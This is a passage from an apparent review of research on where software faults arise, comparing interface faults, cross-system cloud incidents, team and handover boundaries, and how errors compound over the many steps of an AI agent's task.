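In 27 of the 65 test reports, the software was right but testers had misunderstood what it was supposed to do. One tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but the commands ran when the component restarted, as intended. The project made no change in 22 of these cases. Lutz and Mikulski warn that operators could make the same mistake in flight, where the consequences might be serious. A record of software faults would leave out such cases, even though they are mismatches between part of the system and the people who rely on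 it.

### Errors in measuring and control products

Manufacturers of commercial equipment had similar problems. In a 1991 paper, Takeshi Nakajo and Hitoshi Kume analysed about 700 errors in four measuring and control products. Cramer (2022) reviews the paper under its original title, *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships*. Nakajo and Kume used a form of fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure through its possible causes. They traced system failures to program faults, then to human errors, and finally to flaws in how people organised the work.

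Nakajo and Kume identified four main ways in which errors arose. Two involved misunderstandings of hardware or software interface specifications, and two involved misunderstandings of what the system or a module was meant to do. The four may not have been equally common, so interface misunderstandings did not necessarily account for half the errors.

According to Cramer, structured analysis and structured design helped with misunderstandings of interfaces but not of function. These methods require developers to map a system's functions and the data that pass between them before writing code. The map shows how the functions connect, but it can be consistent and still describe the wrong function.

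Nakajo later worked with Azuma and Tada on preventing errors in passing information between software designers. In *A case history development of a foolproofing interface documentation system* (1993), they treated these errors as equivalent to human errors on a production line. They designed a documentation system to prevent them, just as manufacturers arrange work so that it is hard to do wrong.

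### Clusters of faults and scattered faults

If most faults occur in a few components, a team could concentrate its checking there. Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson tested for this pattern in *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System* (2000), using two releases of a large commercial system. About a fifth of the modules contained some 60 per cent of the faults that testers found before release, and an even smaller group contained most of the faults that appeared in use.

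However, the modules with the most faults before release were generally among those with the fewest afterwards, and the reverse was also true. Testers may have examined some modules much more thoroughly than others, in which case a long list of faults would partly be a sign of good testing. A team that used its test records to choose which components to examine again could therefore have picked the wrong ones. Neither the size of the modules nor common measures of their complexity explained the clusters.

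The clustering of faults in a module also doesn't show what type of faults they are. A module that many others use can collect many faults because its own logic is difficult or because programmers whose code calls it keep misunderstanding how it works. Fenton and Ohlsson found that complicated modules were not reliably the faulty ones, which weakens the simplest version of the first explanation but does not establish the second.

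In *Common Trends in Software Fault and Failure Data* (2009), Maggie Hamill and Katerina Goseva-Popstojanova started with individual failures, rather than modules, in two large projects and traced them to the faults behind them. A single failure often came from several faults in different parts of the system. In the satellite-planning program, by contrast, Basili and Perricone found that fixing an error usually meant changing only one module.

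If several faults have to combine to cause a failure, someone checking components separately may prevent it by finding any one of them. But each fault may look harmless on its own, so a checker with limited time may decide not to fix it. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova also found that requirements faults, coding faults and data problems were the three most common types. None of these corresponds neatly to a component or an interface.

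### Code that nobody wrote

In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop asked how often software errors came from missing code, rather than from the existing code that reviewers of a component normally examine. Working with two NASA teams, she collected 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90 per cent of them in aerospace. In each one, software behaved unexpectedly and caused, or nearly caused, deaths, the loss of a mission or another serious problem.

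The teams judged that additional code could have prevented 22 of the incidents, or 40 per cent. In 2007, for example, the computer systems of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first overseas deployment. Prokop doubts that anyone would have thought to write a requirement about the date line, and suggests that a test resembling the actual flight would have been more likely to expose the problem.

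These judgements rely on hindsight, as she acknowledges, and missing code is much easier to identify after an accident than before. The teams decided that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the circumstances in 9 of the 55 incidents, all of which involved missing code. In the other 13 of the 22 incidents with missing code, or 24 per cent of all incidents, the teams thought the developers could have foreseen the need for it.

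Ordinary programming mistakes were less common. The teams attributed 10 incidents, or 18 per cent, to poor programming or to classic computer-science problems such as race conditions. But the collection includes only well-documented incidents, so it omits the many ordinary mistakes that developers find in testing.

Prokop has no category for interface faults. She sorts the incidents by where in the software the error first appeared: 58 per cent in the code or its logic, 16 per cent in stored or configurable data, 15 per cent in sensor input and 11 per cent in commands from operators. She puts the Mars Climate Orbiter under data. In the 23 incidents in the last three groups, the trouble began with something the code received. Some of these would count as interface faults under Perry's definition, and others, such as an operator's mistaken command, probably would not. The first group could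 also include interface faults.

Missing code and interface problems overlap most clearly in the sensor incidents. Additional code could have prevented seven of the eight. The Mars Polar Lander's software mistook a signal for a landing and shut down the engine too early. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the software responded to faulty sensor input in a way the designers had not anticipated, and 346 people died in two crashes. As with Lutz's operating faults, one component lacked a check that was needed because of how another part could behave.

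The software produced wrong output in 85 per cent of the incidents and stopped or failed to respond in only 15 per cent. A timer can detect a program that has stopped responding, but detecting a wrong answer requires an independent way of knowing the right one. Adding a second program may not provide that independence. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote several programs from the same specification. More than one program failed on the same case substantially more often than expected by chance. Prokop therefore recommends that developers of backup systems prioritise separate requirements and tests over a different programming language or operating system. Similarly, a second checker who works from the same incomplete specification as the first may miss the same errors.

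### The shares side by side

All of these records concern software that people wrote, so their percentages may not hold for AI-written code. An incomplete specification can mislead a person or a model. Other causes, such as not knowing what a colleague changed last week, depend on how much of the project a model can see and how many models share the work. Finding out how the proportions change would require counting faults in AI-written code.

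For human work, the reported share of interface faults ranges from 36 to 68 per cent. The definition of an interface fault alone accounts for a 13-point difference within the AT&T survey. The studies also begin recording at different stages, and some count only faults with serious consequences. Averaging the figures would therefore make little sense. Still, interface faults were at least a large minority of recorded faults in every project with a usable percentage, and faults inside components remained common even after reviews and unit tests.

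| Study | What counts as an interface fault | When people recorded the faults | Interface share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | A fault involving something outside a module that the module uses | From coding onwards | 39% |
| Perry and Evangelist | The same definition | During development and later changes | 68% |
| Perry and Stieg | The same definition, applied to 16 of 22 fault types | In testing, after reviews and unit tests | 49% |
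| Perry and Stieg, recounted | Only the nine types that point to another part of the system or other people's changes | In testing, after reviews and unit tests | 36% |
| Lutz | An incorrect interaction with another system component | In integration and system testing; safety-related faults only | Below 48% on Voyager and 53% on Galileo |
| Nakajo and Kume | A misunderstanding of a hardware or software interface specification | During development | No percentage; two of four main mechanisms |
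| Prokop | No such category | After incidents, mostly in flight or service | None; 42% of incidents began with data, sensor input or commands |

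## Incidents in running systems

An incident is a disruption that a system's operators have to deal with, such as an outage or a wave of failed requests. Incident reports cover problems that every review and test missed, while most of the AT&T and NASA records cover faults that testers caught. Incidents also have causes that never appear in software fault logs, such as worn-out hardware, traffic surges and operators' mistakes.

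Outsiders can study only a selection of incidents, because cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage, usually publish detailed reports only on the most severe ones. For *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), Tran, Ha and colleagues collected public reports to test how well AI models diagnose incidents. They considered nine cloud services and rejected three because most of their reports gave too little detail about causes and remedies. They also left out Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose reports were thorough but numbered only 17. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of outage data, found a stated cause for only 2.1 per cent of AWS events.

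### Failures between systems that work correctly

Tang and colleagues searched public incident reports for cross-system interaction failures, in which neither system is faulty by its own specification. Their definition covers only systems that are independent of each other. It excludes cases where one system goes down and another cannot handle the outage, and mismatches between a program and a software library built into it.

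A Google outage in December 2020 began with an error passed between two systems. One monitored how much computing capacity each service used, and the other set each service's quota from those figures. A monitor that was no longer registered reported a usage of 0 for the system that handles user IDs. The quota system treated the 0 as the expected load and cut the ID system's quota, causing an outage that spread to YouTube and Gmail.

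Tang and colleagues read 55 incident reports: 20 recent ones each from Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, and all 15 that AWS had published in full. They judged that cross-system failures caused 11 of the incidents, or 20 per cent. Those 11 lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services. There is no matching median for the other 44, so these figures don't show whether cross-system failures last longer than other kinds.

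The 20 per cent is a rough estimate. The reports were often short, and Tang and colleagues had to use their best judgement. Even if the 55 incidents were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 32 per cent.

### Where the 37 per cent comes from

Public reports contained too little detail to show what had gone wrong, so Tang and colleagues turned to seven open-source systems that companies often run together. These included Spark, HDFS and Hive, which lets people query stored data as tables. Their developers discuss problems in public databases. Tang and colleagues found 1,428 resolved problems that had occurred in real use, were at least of "major" severity, and had the names of two or more of the systems in their title or summary. They took a random sample of 360, and two people classified each one independently. The sample contained 120 cross-system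 failures and 26 cases where one system had gone down. The rest did not involve several systems.

Tang and colleagues also give a figure of 37 per cent for open-source systems, but this is a share of problems that had already been marked as possibly involving several systems. *What Bugs Live in the Cloud?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2014) had labelled 3,655 important problems in six cloud systems, some of them as "cross system". Tang and colleagues applied their own selection criteria to the problems with this label, which left 105, and found that 39 met their strict definition.

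Cross-system failures must make up a much smaller share of all problems. Gunawi and colleagues gave the label to 172 of 1,244 problems (14 per cent) in the database HBase and 49 of 711 (7 per cent) in another database, Cassandra. If 37 per cent of those met the strict definition, cross-system failures would make up about 5 per cent of the problems in HBase and 3 per cent in Cassandra.

### A file size of −1

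One of the 120 cases, documented in the developers' own reports, is a mismatch between Spark and HDFS over compressed files. Spark divides a large file into ranges that different machines can read at the same time. Each range has a starting position and a length in bytes. Some compressed files can't be split, and one user's program described such a file as a single range with a start of 0 and a length of −1, where −1 meant that the file was compressed.

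Early versions of Spark accepted negative lengths. Version 2.2 added a check that every length was zero or more, and the user's jobs began to fail, according to the original Apache Spark bug report, *Processing Compressed HDFS files with spark failing with error*. Lutz had found that missing checks on incoming data caused many dangerous faults in spacecraft software, but here adding a check caused the failure, because it rejected a value that another component had a reason to send. A reviewer who saw only the new line of code would probably have approved it, since a negative length looks like a mistake.

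Tang and colleagues describe the −1 as coming from HDFS, but according to the bug report, it came from custom code that read the HDFS files. That code is a third component, which makes it less clear whose specification applies. Someone could also call this an ordinary fault in Spark 2.2, since that version broke jobs that used to run. So even with a strict definition, two analysts might classify the case differently.

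Spark's developers fixed the problem by lowering the minimum permitted length from 0 to −1. A follow-up report, Apache Spark's *Allow setting -1 as split size for InputFileBlock*, lists the fix under version 3.0.0. The jobs could run again, but −1 remained a special value, and any other program not written to handle it could fail in the same way.

### Mismatched descriptions and narrow fixes

Of the 120 failures, 61 involved data that one system stored or sent and another used. In 50 of these (82 per cent), the systems disagreed about metadata, information that describes other data, such as file names, column types or whether a file is compressed. In one case, Spark could not read the column names in files that Hive had written. The other 11 cases involved different assumptions about how operations on the data worked, such as whether items would stay in order. Another 39 failures involved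 configuration or monitoring, and 20 involved tasks such as scheduling and allocating resources.

Developers often fixed the symptom and left the fragile interaction in place. Of the 115 failures fixed in code, they dealt with 46 (40 per cent) by adding or improving checks or error handling, as in the Spark case. They changed the interaction itself in the other 69, although some of those changes only made the failure less likely to recur. In all but one case, the fix was in the system that made the request. Its developers had more reason to act, and changing the other system could have broken other programs that used it. Those programs remained exposed to the same problem.

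Developers made 68 of the 115 fixes in "connectors", the modules a system uses to communicate with others. Connectors make up less than 5 per cent of the code, so they are a sensible place to look for cross-system problems. But these numbers do not give the fault rate of connectors relative to the rest of the code, because the 115 fixes exclude the ordinary faults found there.

In 89 of the 120 cases, a system crashed or hung, or a job failed, so a test that ran the two systems together could have exposed the problem. However, Tang and colleagues warn that people are more likely to notice and report a crash than a silent error. A mismatch like the Mars Climate Orbiter's could easily be missing from the data.

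### Testing two systems together

Spark had many integration tests, but only 6 per cent of them ran Spark with another system it depended on. Each of those tests used one version of the other system, which might not be the version a customer had.

Tang and colleagues built a simple tool to test Spark and Hive together. They generated 422 values covering all the supported types of data, about half of them valid and half invalid. The tool wrote each value through one interface and read it back through the same interface or another, using three file formats. It then applied three rules:

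- A valid value should come back unchanged.
- The software should reject an invalid value, or correct it and tell the user.
- The result should be the same whichever interface and file format the tool used.

The tool found 15 discrepancies, even though developers had already fixed many problems between the two systems. For example, when a decimal number had too many digits, one Spark interface stopped with an error and another replaced the number with an empty value. Certain small whole numbers could not be read back after Spark stored them in one of the formats.

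The three rules don't require anyone to know in advance how Spark and Hive should divide their work, so this kind of test is easy to extend. But it would miss an error that affected every interface in the same way. Developers acknowledged nine of the 15 discrepancies and confirmed only two as bugs. They said users could resolve many of the others by changing settings, but one part of Spark alone has more than 350 settings.

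### One program becomes many services

Many companies have divided large programs into microservices, small programs that each handle one function and communicate over a network. The conference talk *Cross-System Interaction Failures* (Xu and Sun, 2024) argues that this makes each part simpler but the interactions between parts more complex and varied. If so, companies that make this change should see more incidents at the interfaces between services.

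Carbon Health, a US healthcare company with about 100 clinics, started moving features out of one large program in mid-2021 and created more than 20 microservices over two years. In *Incidents During Microservice Decomposition*, Eldenk and Çetin (2025), who both worked at the company, analysed 107 incidents there from June 2020 to February 2025. They sorted the incidents into ten categories, and an incident could belong to more than one.

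| Category | 2020 (from June) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring (restructuring or moving code) | 0 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Database | 2 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Over-fetching (requesting too much data) | 1 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Infrastructure | 0 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Breaking changes | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All ten categories, including overlaps | 7 | 39 | 74 | 28 | 17 |

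Refactoring incidents at Carbon Health went from none in 2021 to 13 in 2022, the year the company worked most on splitting its program. These weren't necessarily interface faults, because a mistake made while moving code can lie entirely inside one component. The closest category to an interface fault is "breaking changes", in which an update makes a service incompatible with the web or mobile apps that use it. Those incidents stayed at three or four a year from 2021 to 2024. The figures show that splitting the program was risky while it was under way, but they don't show a lasting rise in interface faults.

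The split moved some performance problems from the database to the application code. Engineers had banned database queries that combined data from different areas of the business, so the application had to fetch each area's data separately and combine it. The application code sometimes requested far more data than it needed.

Other changes at Carbon Health make it hard to say how many incidents the split caused. The company had about 10 developers in 2020, 100 in 2022 and 30 by 2025, and more developers would probably have meant more incidents even without the split. The pandemic put the system under heavy load in 2021, when the company was mainly handling vaccinations and tests. Incident reports also became less detailed after 2024.

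Eldenk and Çetin believe that dividing the original program into cleaner internal modules helped more than moving features into separate services, and recommend doing that first. The company made both changes in the same period, so they base this mainly on their own experience.

### Errors at a payment interface

Companies also connect their software to services that other companies run. The payment processor Adyen, for example, receives requests from merchants' software through a web API, which is a published set of commands and data formats. *An Exploratory Study on Faults in Web API Integration* (Aué, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) examined requests to Adyen that ended in an error message over 28 days. Errors that affected at least ten merchants accounted for 2.43 million messages and were traced to 69 distinct faults.

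The merchants' software caused 39 of the faults and at least 80 per cent of the error messages. Shoppers caused 25 faults, for example by mistyping card details. Adyen caused three, and third parties such as banks caused two. Which cause is most important depends on whether one counts faults, error messages or affected merchants. Some shares in the table are ranges because many error messages had more than one possible cause.

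| Cause | Distinct faults | Share of error messages | Share of affected merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant's software repeats a request | 3 | 36% | 12% |
| Merchant's software omits data | 12 | 23–29% | 20–24% |
| Merchant's account has the wrong settings | 2 | 17% | 20–21% |
| Merchant's software sends invalid data | 17 | 3–11% | 24–62% |
| A third party fails | 2 | 0.4–0.9% | 22–47% |

Repeated requests produced the most error messages but affected relatively few merchants. Third-party failures produced less than 1 per cent of the messages but affected at least a fifth of the merchants.

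Poor documentation and misleading error messages may also contribute to the errors blamed on merchants' software. When Aué and colleagues surveyed developers who had worked with various web APIs, 13 of the 18 who suggested ways to prevent problems wanted better documentation, including clearer limits on what each request could contain. A merchant's programmer who omits a required value may not know it is required. Some of Adyen's error messages were also misleading. One indicated an unsupported currency when the request was missing a value.

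This study can't show what share of errors occur at interfaces, because all the errors it covers occurred at one interface. It also covers only requests that Adyen's software rejected, so it would miss cases where a merchant sent the wrong amount and the payment went through.

### Mismatches between versions

Two versions of the same program can also be incompatible. During an upgrade, the new version often has to read files the old one wrote, or exchange messages with machines still running the old one. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines 123 upgrade failures in eight open-source systems. About two thirds came from incompatible interactions between versions. In one case, the new version required an ID in every saved file, but the old version had never written one, and the upgrade brought down every worker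 machine.

Users encountered 63 per cent of the upgrade faults only after release, partly because standard tests run one version at a time. Two thirds of the upgrade failures affected all or most users, compared with 24 per cent of failures in general in an earlier study. Upgrade failures are rare, but each is more likely than most failures to appear in a collection of severe incidents.

More than 70 per cent of the upgrade failures would have appeared if developers had run their existing tests during an upgrade between the right two versions. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that did this and found 20 previously unknown upgrade failures in four systems.

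Microsoft researchers found similar problems in Azure. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019) summarises their study of 112 severe incidents that software bugs caused over six months in 2018. In 21 per cent of these, components made conflicting assumptions about the format of data, often because somebody had updated one of them. Tang and colleagues cite the 21 per cent as a share of cloud incidents at Azure, but software bugs caused only about 40 per cent of incidents in that period. Conflicts over data formats therefore caused about 8 per cent of all incidents.

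### Why 20 per cent and 39 to 68 per cent can both be right

The 20 per cent of public cloud incidents is lower than the 39 to 68 per cent in the published counts of development faults, partly because the strict definition leaves out most of what the development studies counted. For example, Basili and Perricone classed a wrong declaration of memory shared by two modules as an interface error. If a fault like that brought down a Google service, Tang and colleagues would treat it as an ordinary failure inside one system.

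The incidents also include many that had nothing to do with faulty code. If software bugs caused 40 per cent of the 55 public incidents, the same share as at Azure in 2018, there would be 22 such incidents, and the 11 cross-system failures would equal half that number. The true share would be lower, because some cross-system failures involve configuration or monitoring rather than a bug. Even so, comparing cross-system failures with only the incidents caused by bugs, instead of with all incidents, brings the two sets of figures much closer together.

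*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows both effects in one set of severe incidents at Microsoft services that run AI models such as GPT-4. The study assigns each incident one main cause, so the categories can be added together.

| What counts as an interface problem | Share of severe incidents |
|---|---|
| Code bugs that require changes to several services | 6.3% |
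| Also configuration updates that conflict with other components or versions | 12.7% |
| Also bugs that let through data a model cannot use | 19.4% |
| Also customers' incorrect use of the service | 33.5% |

The narrowest of these categories covers 6.3 per cent of the incidents but 29 per cent of those that Chen and colleagues attributed to code bugs. Even the broadest covers only about a third of the incidents, and its definition is debatable because a customer's mistake need not involve a misunderstanding of the service.

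Earlier checks can also raise or lower the share, depending on which faults they remove. For example, *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* reports very few errors in Azure's configuration files, although such errors were common elsewhere, and attributes this to the tools Microsoft used to catch bugs before release. The choice of which incidents to publish matters too. Publishing only severe incidents probably raises the share if mismatches between systems are as damaging as upgrade failures.

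For these reasons, the 20 per cent can't be used as *s*, the share of all faults that checkers of separate components would miss. It leaves out interface faults that engineers caught before release and interface faults inside a single system. Public incident reports don't contain the missing numbers, but a cloud provider could estimate them by applying the same definition to its test records and its incidents.

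## Divided teams and handovers between people

Fault records usually show which components were involved, but seldom which people had failed to talk to each other. Faults between components are hard to separate from failures of communication between people. Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that any organisation that designs a system will produce "a design whose structure is a copy of the organization's communication structure". The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because, as Conway recalls, he had not proved his thesis. Fred Brooks later called the idea "Conway's Law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

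If Conway was right, the interface between two components is often also a boundary between two teams. Faults there could come from the technical difficulty of joining the components, from poor contact between the teams, or from both. The Mars Climate Orbiter's unit error crossed from one organisation's software to another's, and Lutz traced most interface faults in her spacecraft data to poor communication between teams. To find out how much the team boundary matters, researchers need to measure it separately or, better, change it and observe the effect.

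### Integration across two sites

Herbsleb and Grinter (1999), in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, studied a telecommunications product that Lucent Technologies developed mainly at one site in Britain and another in Germany. They interviewed ten managers and technical leads about working across sites. Integration came up as a particular difficulty, so they held eight more interviews about it, and read project documents and the sites' own review of their first release.

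The teams' specifications for the interfaces between their components often left out details such as message types and assumptions about speed. Each team tested its code against simulators it had written to imitate the other teams' components. A simulator contained its author's assumptions about the other component, so a unit test could pass even when those assumptions were wrong. The conflicts appeared only when developers tried to run the real components together.

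Developers noticed many other gaps early and settled them informally, but usually did not record what they had agreed. In one case, two developers decided that one component would check all the data it sent to the other. The testers did not know this because it was not in the only specification they had. They sent bad data to the receiving component and filed a series of bug reports, although the code worked as the developers intended.

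People discovered some conflicts by chance. Two colleagues chatting at work found that they had different ideas about which circuit board would carry a particular chip, and they resolved it in minutes. Neither had known there was anything to discuss, so a better telephone line or a directory of experts would not have helped. People at different sites rarely had such conversations. One developer estimated that the discussions for a small change took an hour within a site. Across sites, they took a day if the change was trivial and several days if it wasn't.

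Herbsleb and Grinter's interviews show how separation can hide a mismatch, but not how many faults the separation caused. The study did not count faults or compare the project with a similar one at a single site. The German and British groups also differed in language, experience and engineering background, and the British site was new. Things improved after about half a dozen British developers spent long periods in Germany, often months. Closer contact between the sites may explain the improvement, but the project was also maturing, and nobody measured the effect on faults.

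### Missing conversations on an aircraft engine

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) reports how often teams failed to communicate while developing the PW4098, a commercial aircraft engine from Pratt & Whitney. The engine had 54 main components in eight systems. One team worked on each component, and six more worked on integration.

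Sosa and colleagues asked design experts which components depended on which others, for example because one passed heat or vibration to another. This gave 569 design interfaces, each with a direction. They also surveyed the teams about whom they had asked for technical information during detailed design, and 57 of the 60 answered. The researchers then compared the two lists for the 54 component teams.

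For 220 of the 569 interfaces (39 per cent), the team whose component depended on another did not report direct contact with the other component's design team. The match with the 39 per cent in Basili and Perricone's study is a coincidence, since that figure is a share of faults rather than interfaces. Most of the 220 interfaces did not cause serious trouble.

Contact was much more common when both teams belonged to the same group, as the supplement to the paper by Sosa and colleagues shows.

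| Design interfaces | Number | Matched by direct contact |
|---|---|---|
| Between teams in the same group | 231 | 81% |
| Between teams in different groups | 338 | 48% |
| Strong interfaces between different groups | 115 | 54% |
| Weak interfaces between different groups | 223 | 45% |

Interfaces between groups made up 59 per cent of all interfaces but about 80 per cent of those without direct contact. Across groups, the difference in contact between strong and weak interfaces (54 and 45 per cent) was small enough to be due to chance, although teams might be expected to make a special effort for the strong ones, where several kinds of dependency have a large effect on how a component works. Engineers said in later interviews that they had often mistaken strong interfaces with other groups for weak ones.

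According to Sosa and colleagues, missing a weak interface typically reduced performance or durability slightly. Two missed strong interfaces caused major setbacks, both involving excessive loads on parts of the engine. Early tests exposed one, which led to a redesign and rebuilt test engines. The other was found only after engines had entered service, and it cost substantially more to fix. Groups had no direct contact about roughly 53 of the strong interfaces between them, so most of these gaps did not lead to a major setback.

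Some teams without direct contact may have learned what they needed through a third team. The comparison also leaves out the six integration teams, which talked to almost everyone. Sosa and colleagues claim only an association between interfaces and contact.

The survey also found 74 cases of contact where the experts had listed no interface. Many of the cases between the more self-contained systems involved real dependencies that the experts had missed. A checker using the official list of interfaces would not have known to look for these dependencies.

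### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested whether the structure of the organisation that builds a piece of software predicts its failures. They studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up Windows Vista, built from more than 50 million lines of code. For each binary they calculated eight measures, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had left Microsoft, and how widely the edits were spread across the company. They then used these measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release.

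In the table, precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

| Model based on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
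| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model did best on both, but not all of its eight measures concern team boundaries. One is the number of edits, which the model based on code changes also includes. A difficult binary may need more edits and involve more engineers, in which case its difficulty would explain both the number of engineers and the failures. Nagappan and colleagues also did not sort the failures into interface and component faults.

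*Putting it All Together* (2009) predicts failures in Vista and in Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, using a network that links components to the components they depend on and to the people who worked on them. The predictions were at least as good as those of earlier methods in every case, with precision and recall as high as 85 per cent. However, because the predictions use both kinds of link together, their accuracy does not show how much each kind contributes to the failures.

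### Technical and human dependencies together

Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues (2009), in *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures*, compared the two kinds of boundary directly. They used eight years of development data from two companies, covering 154 developers, and customer-reported faults. They distinguished three kinds of dependency. Syntactic dependencies are visible in the code, as when one function calls another. Logical dependencies link files that developers tend to change together, even if neither file mentions the other. Work dependencies link the developers.

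Logical dependencies, syntactic dependencies and dependencies in the flow of work between developers were all associated with more faults. Logical dependencies, which are technical relationships that are hard to see in the code, explained the most variation. Dependencies between developers mattered less than these but more than syntactic ones.

In a later study, *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, Cataldo and Herbsleb examined whether developers who needed to coordinate had a way to do so. They studied a data-storage project with 114 developers and a car-software project with 380. They identified pairs of developers whose work was interdependent and calculated the share of those pairs who had a channel for coordination, such as belonging to the same team. If ten pairs needed to coordinate and four were teammates, the share would be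 0.4.

Files with higher team scores were less likely to need repairs for faults found late in testing or after release. In the storage project, the estimated probability of such a fault was 18.6 per cent lower at the highest observed score than at the lowest. In the car project, it was 7.6 per cent lower. These estimates allow for file size and several kinds of dependency, but they are still correlations, because managers did not assign people to teams at random.

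These needs also kept changing. In an average month, a developer on the storage project had about 27 coordination needs, 3 of them new. On the car project, 5 of about 26 were new. The share of interdependent pairs within a single team fell over time on both projects, so a division of work that suited the early design gradually stopped matching the software.

### The claim about 80 per cent of medical errors

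Hospitals give a clearer view of handovers between people. When a doctor's shift ends, a colleague takes over the same patients and job, much as one AI agent may continue another's unfinished task. The work is divided in time, and most of what the second doctor knows about the first one's plans has to come from the handover.

The common claim that about 80 per cent of serious medical errors involve miscommunication at a handover deserves little weight without a defined sample and a rule for classifying errors. The figure depends on which errors it includes, and on whether the miscommunication had to cause the error or only occur somewhere in the patient's care. Without those details, it also can't be compared with the software percentages.

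Better handovers might prevent fewer than 80 per cent of serious errors even if the 80 per cent figure is correct, because an error can involve a poor handover and several other mistakes, any of which might have been enough to harm the patient. Finding out how many errors they would prevent requires improving handovers and counting the errors again.

### Changing the handover

I-PASS is a programme that changes how doctors hand over patients. The first four letters stand for what the outgoing doctor should cover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, and situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong. The final S stands for synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor summarises what they have heard so that the outgoing doctor can notice a misunderstanding while both are still present.

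A 2014 study by Starmer and colleagues compared medical errors and preventable harm at nine hospitals before and after the programme began. Unlike the four studies of engineering teams, it examined a deliberate change in how people handed over work.

But the study had no randomly assigned control group, so a fall in errors could also come from other safety work, closer supervision or a change in the patients. Staff who know a new programme has begun may also record errors differently. Randomly choosing which hospitals start first would address much of this, because researchers could compare them with the hospitals still waiting.

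An intervention can also provide evidence without requiring anyone to decide where each error belongs, as a fault count does. If researchers count all medical errors and better handovers alone cause the total to fall, at least that share of errors must have depended on handovers in some way. The true share is probably higher, since no programme fixes every bad handover.

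## Why correct parts can make a wrong whole

Careful work on every piece of a task can still produce a wrong result. Small chances of error add up over many pieces, and the number of places where pieces meet can grow much faster than the number of pieces. Even if each piece has no mistakes inside it, the pieces may rest on assumptions that cannot all be true. Probability theory and logic show fairly precisely when these problems arise, though not how often.

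### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each with an independent probability *p* of error. The task succeeds only if every step is right, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, a task of 20 steps succeeds 82 per cent of the time and a task of 100 steps 37 per cent. The chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps, a figure that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses as a baseline for AI agents.

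In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success drops to a chosen level *s*. If each step has an error rate of *p*, the number is ln *s* / ln(1 − *p*). Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the length of task with a 50 per cent chance of success from 69 steps to 693, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks.

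*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves its formula by assuming that steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct if and only if every step is correct. Both assumptions are often false in real work.

### When errors are not independent

The same number of errors spoils fewer tasks when the errors tend to occur together. If a model misunderstands one task in a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other errors, its error rate per step is 1 per cent, yet it completes 99 per cent of 20-step tasks. If no two errors ever fall in the same task, a model with the same error rate completes only 80 per cent. The formula's 82 per cent is close to this worst case. With a 5 per cent error rate, the model could complete anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent of tasks, and the formula gives 36 per cent.

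*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with the results of 19 AI models working in simulated business systems, on jobs such as renewing an expired login and fetching a reading. The models did each subtask separately and also did chains of up to 20. Multiplying the success rates on separate subtasks predicted that the models would complete 41.4 per cent of the 20-subtask chains, but they completed 74.4 per cent. Both figures exclude two simulated systems in which no model completed the longest chains.

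One likely reason is that a model that handles the early parts of a system usually handles the later ones too. But the grading checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on. Successful runs took a median of 14 calls to the system for 20 subtasks, so many of the subtasks can't have been necessary. Part of the gap therefore comes from counting too many subtasks rather than from any link between errors.

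The formula also assumes that one error ruins the whole task, but in *Harness-Bench* (2026), 403 of the 1,400 agent runs that earned full marks contained an error. Among the 727 runs with errors in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed the task in 60.0 per cent of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0 per cent where they recovered from only some, and 20.6 per cent where they recovered from none. Easier tasks may explain part of the difference, since they probably make both recovery and completion more likely. Still, correcting errors as they occur can make even very long tasks feasible.

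Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem. The experiment is useful because the researchers chose where the errors went, whereas in most other studies, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out, hard tasks may cause both early and later errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, accordingly treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law.

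### Counting the interfaces

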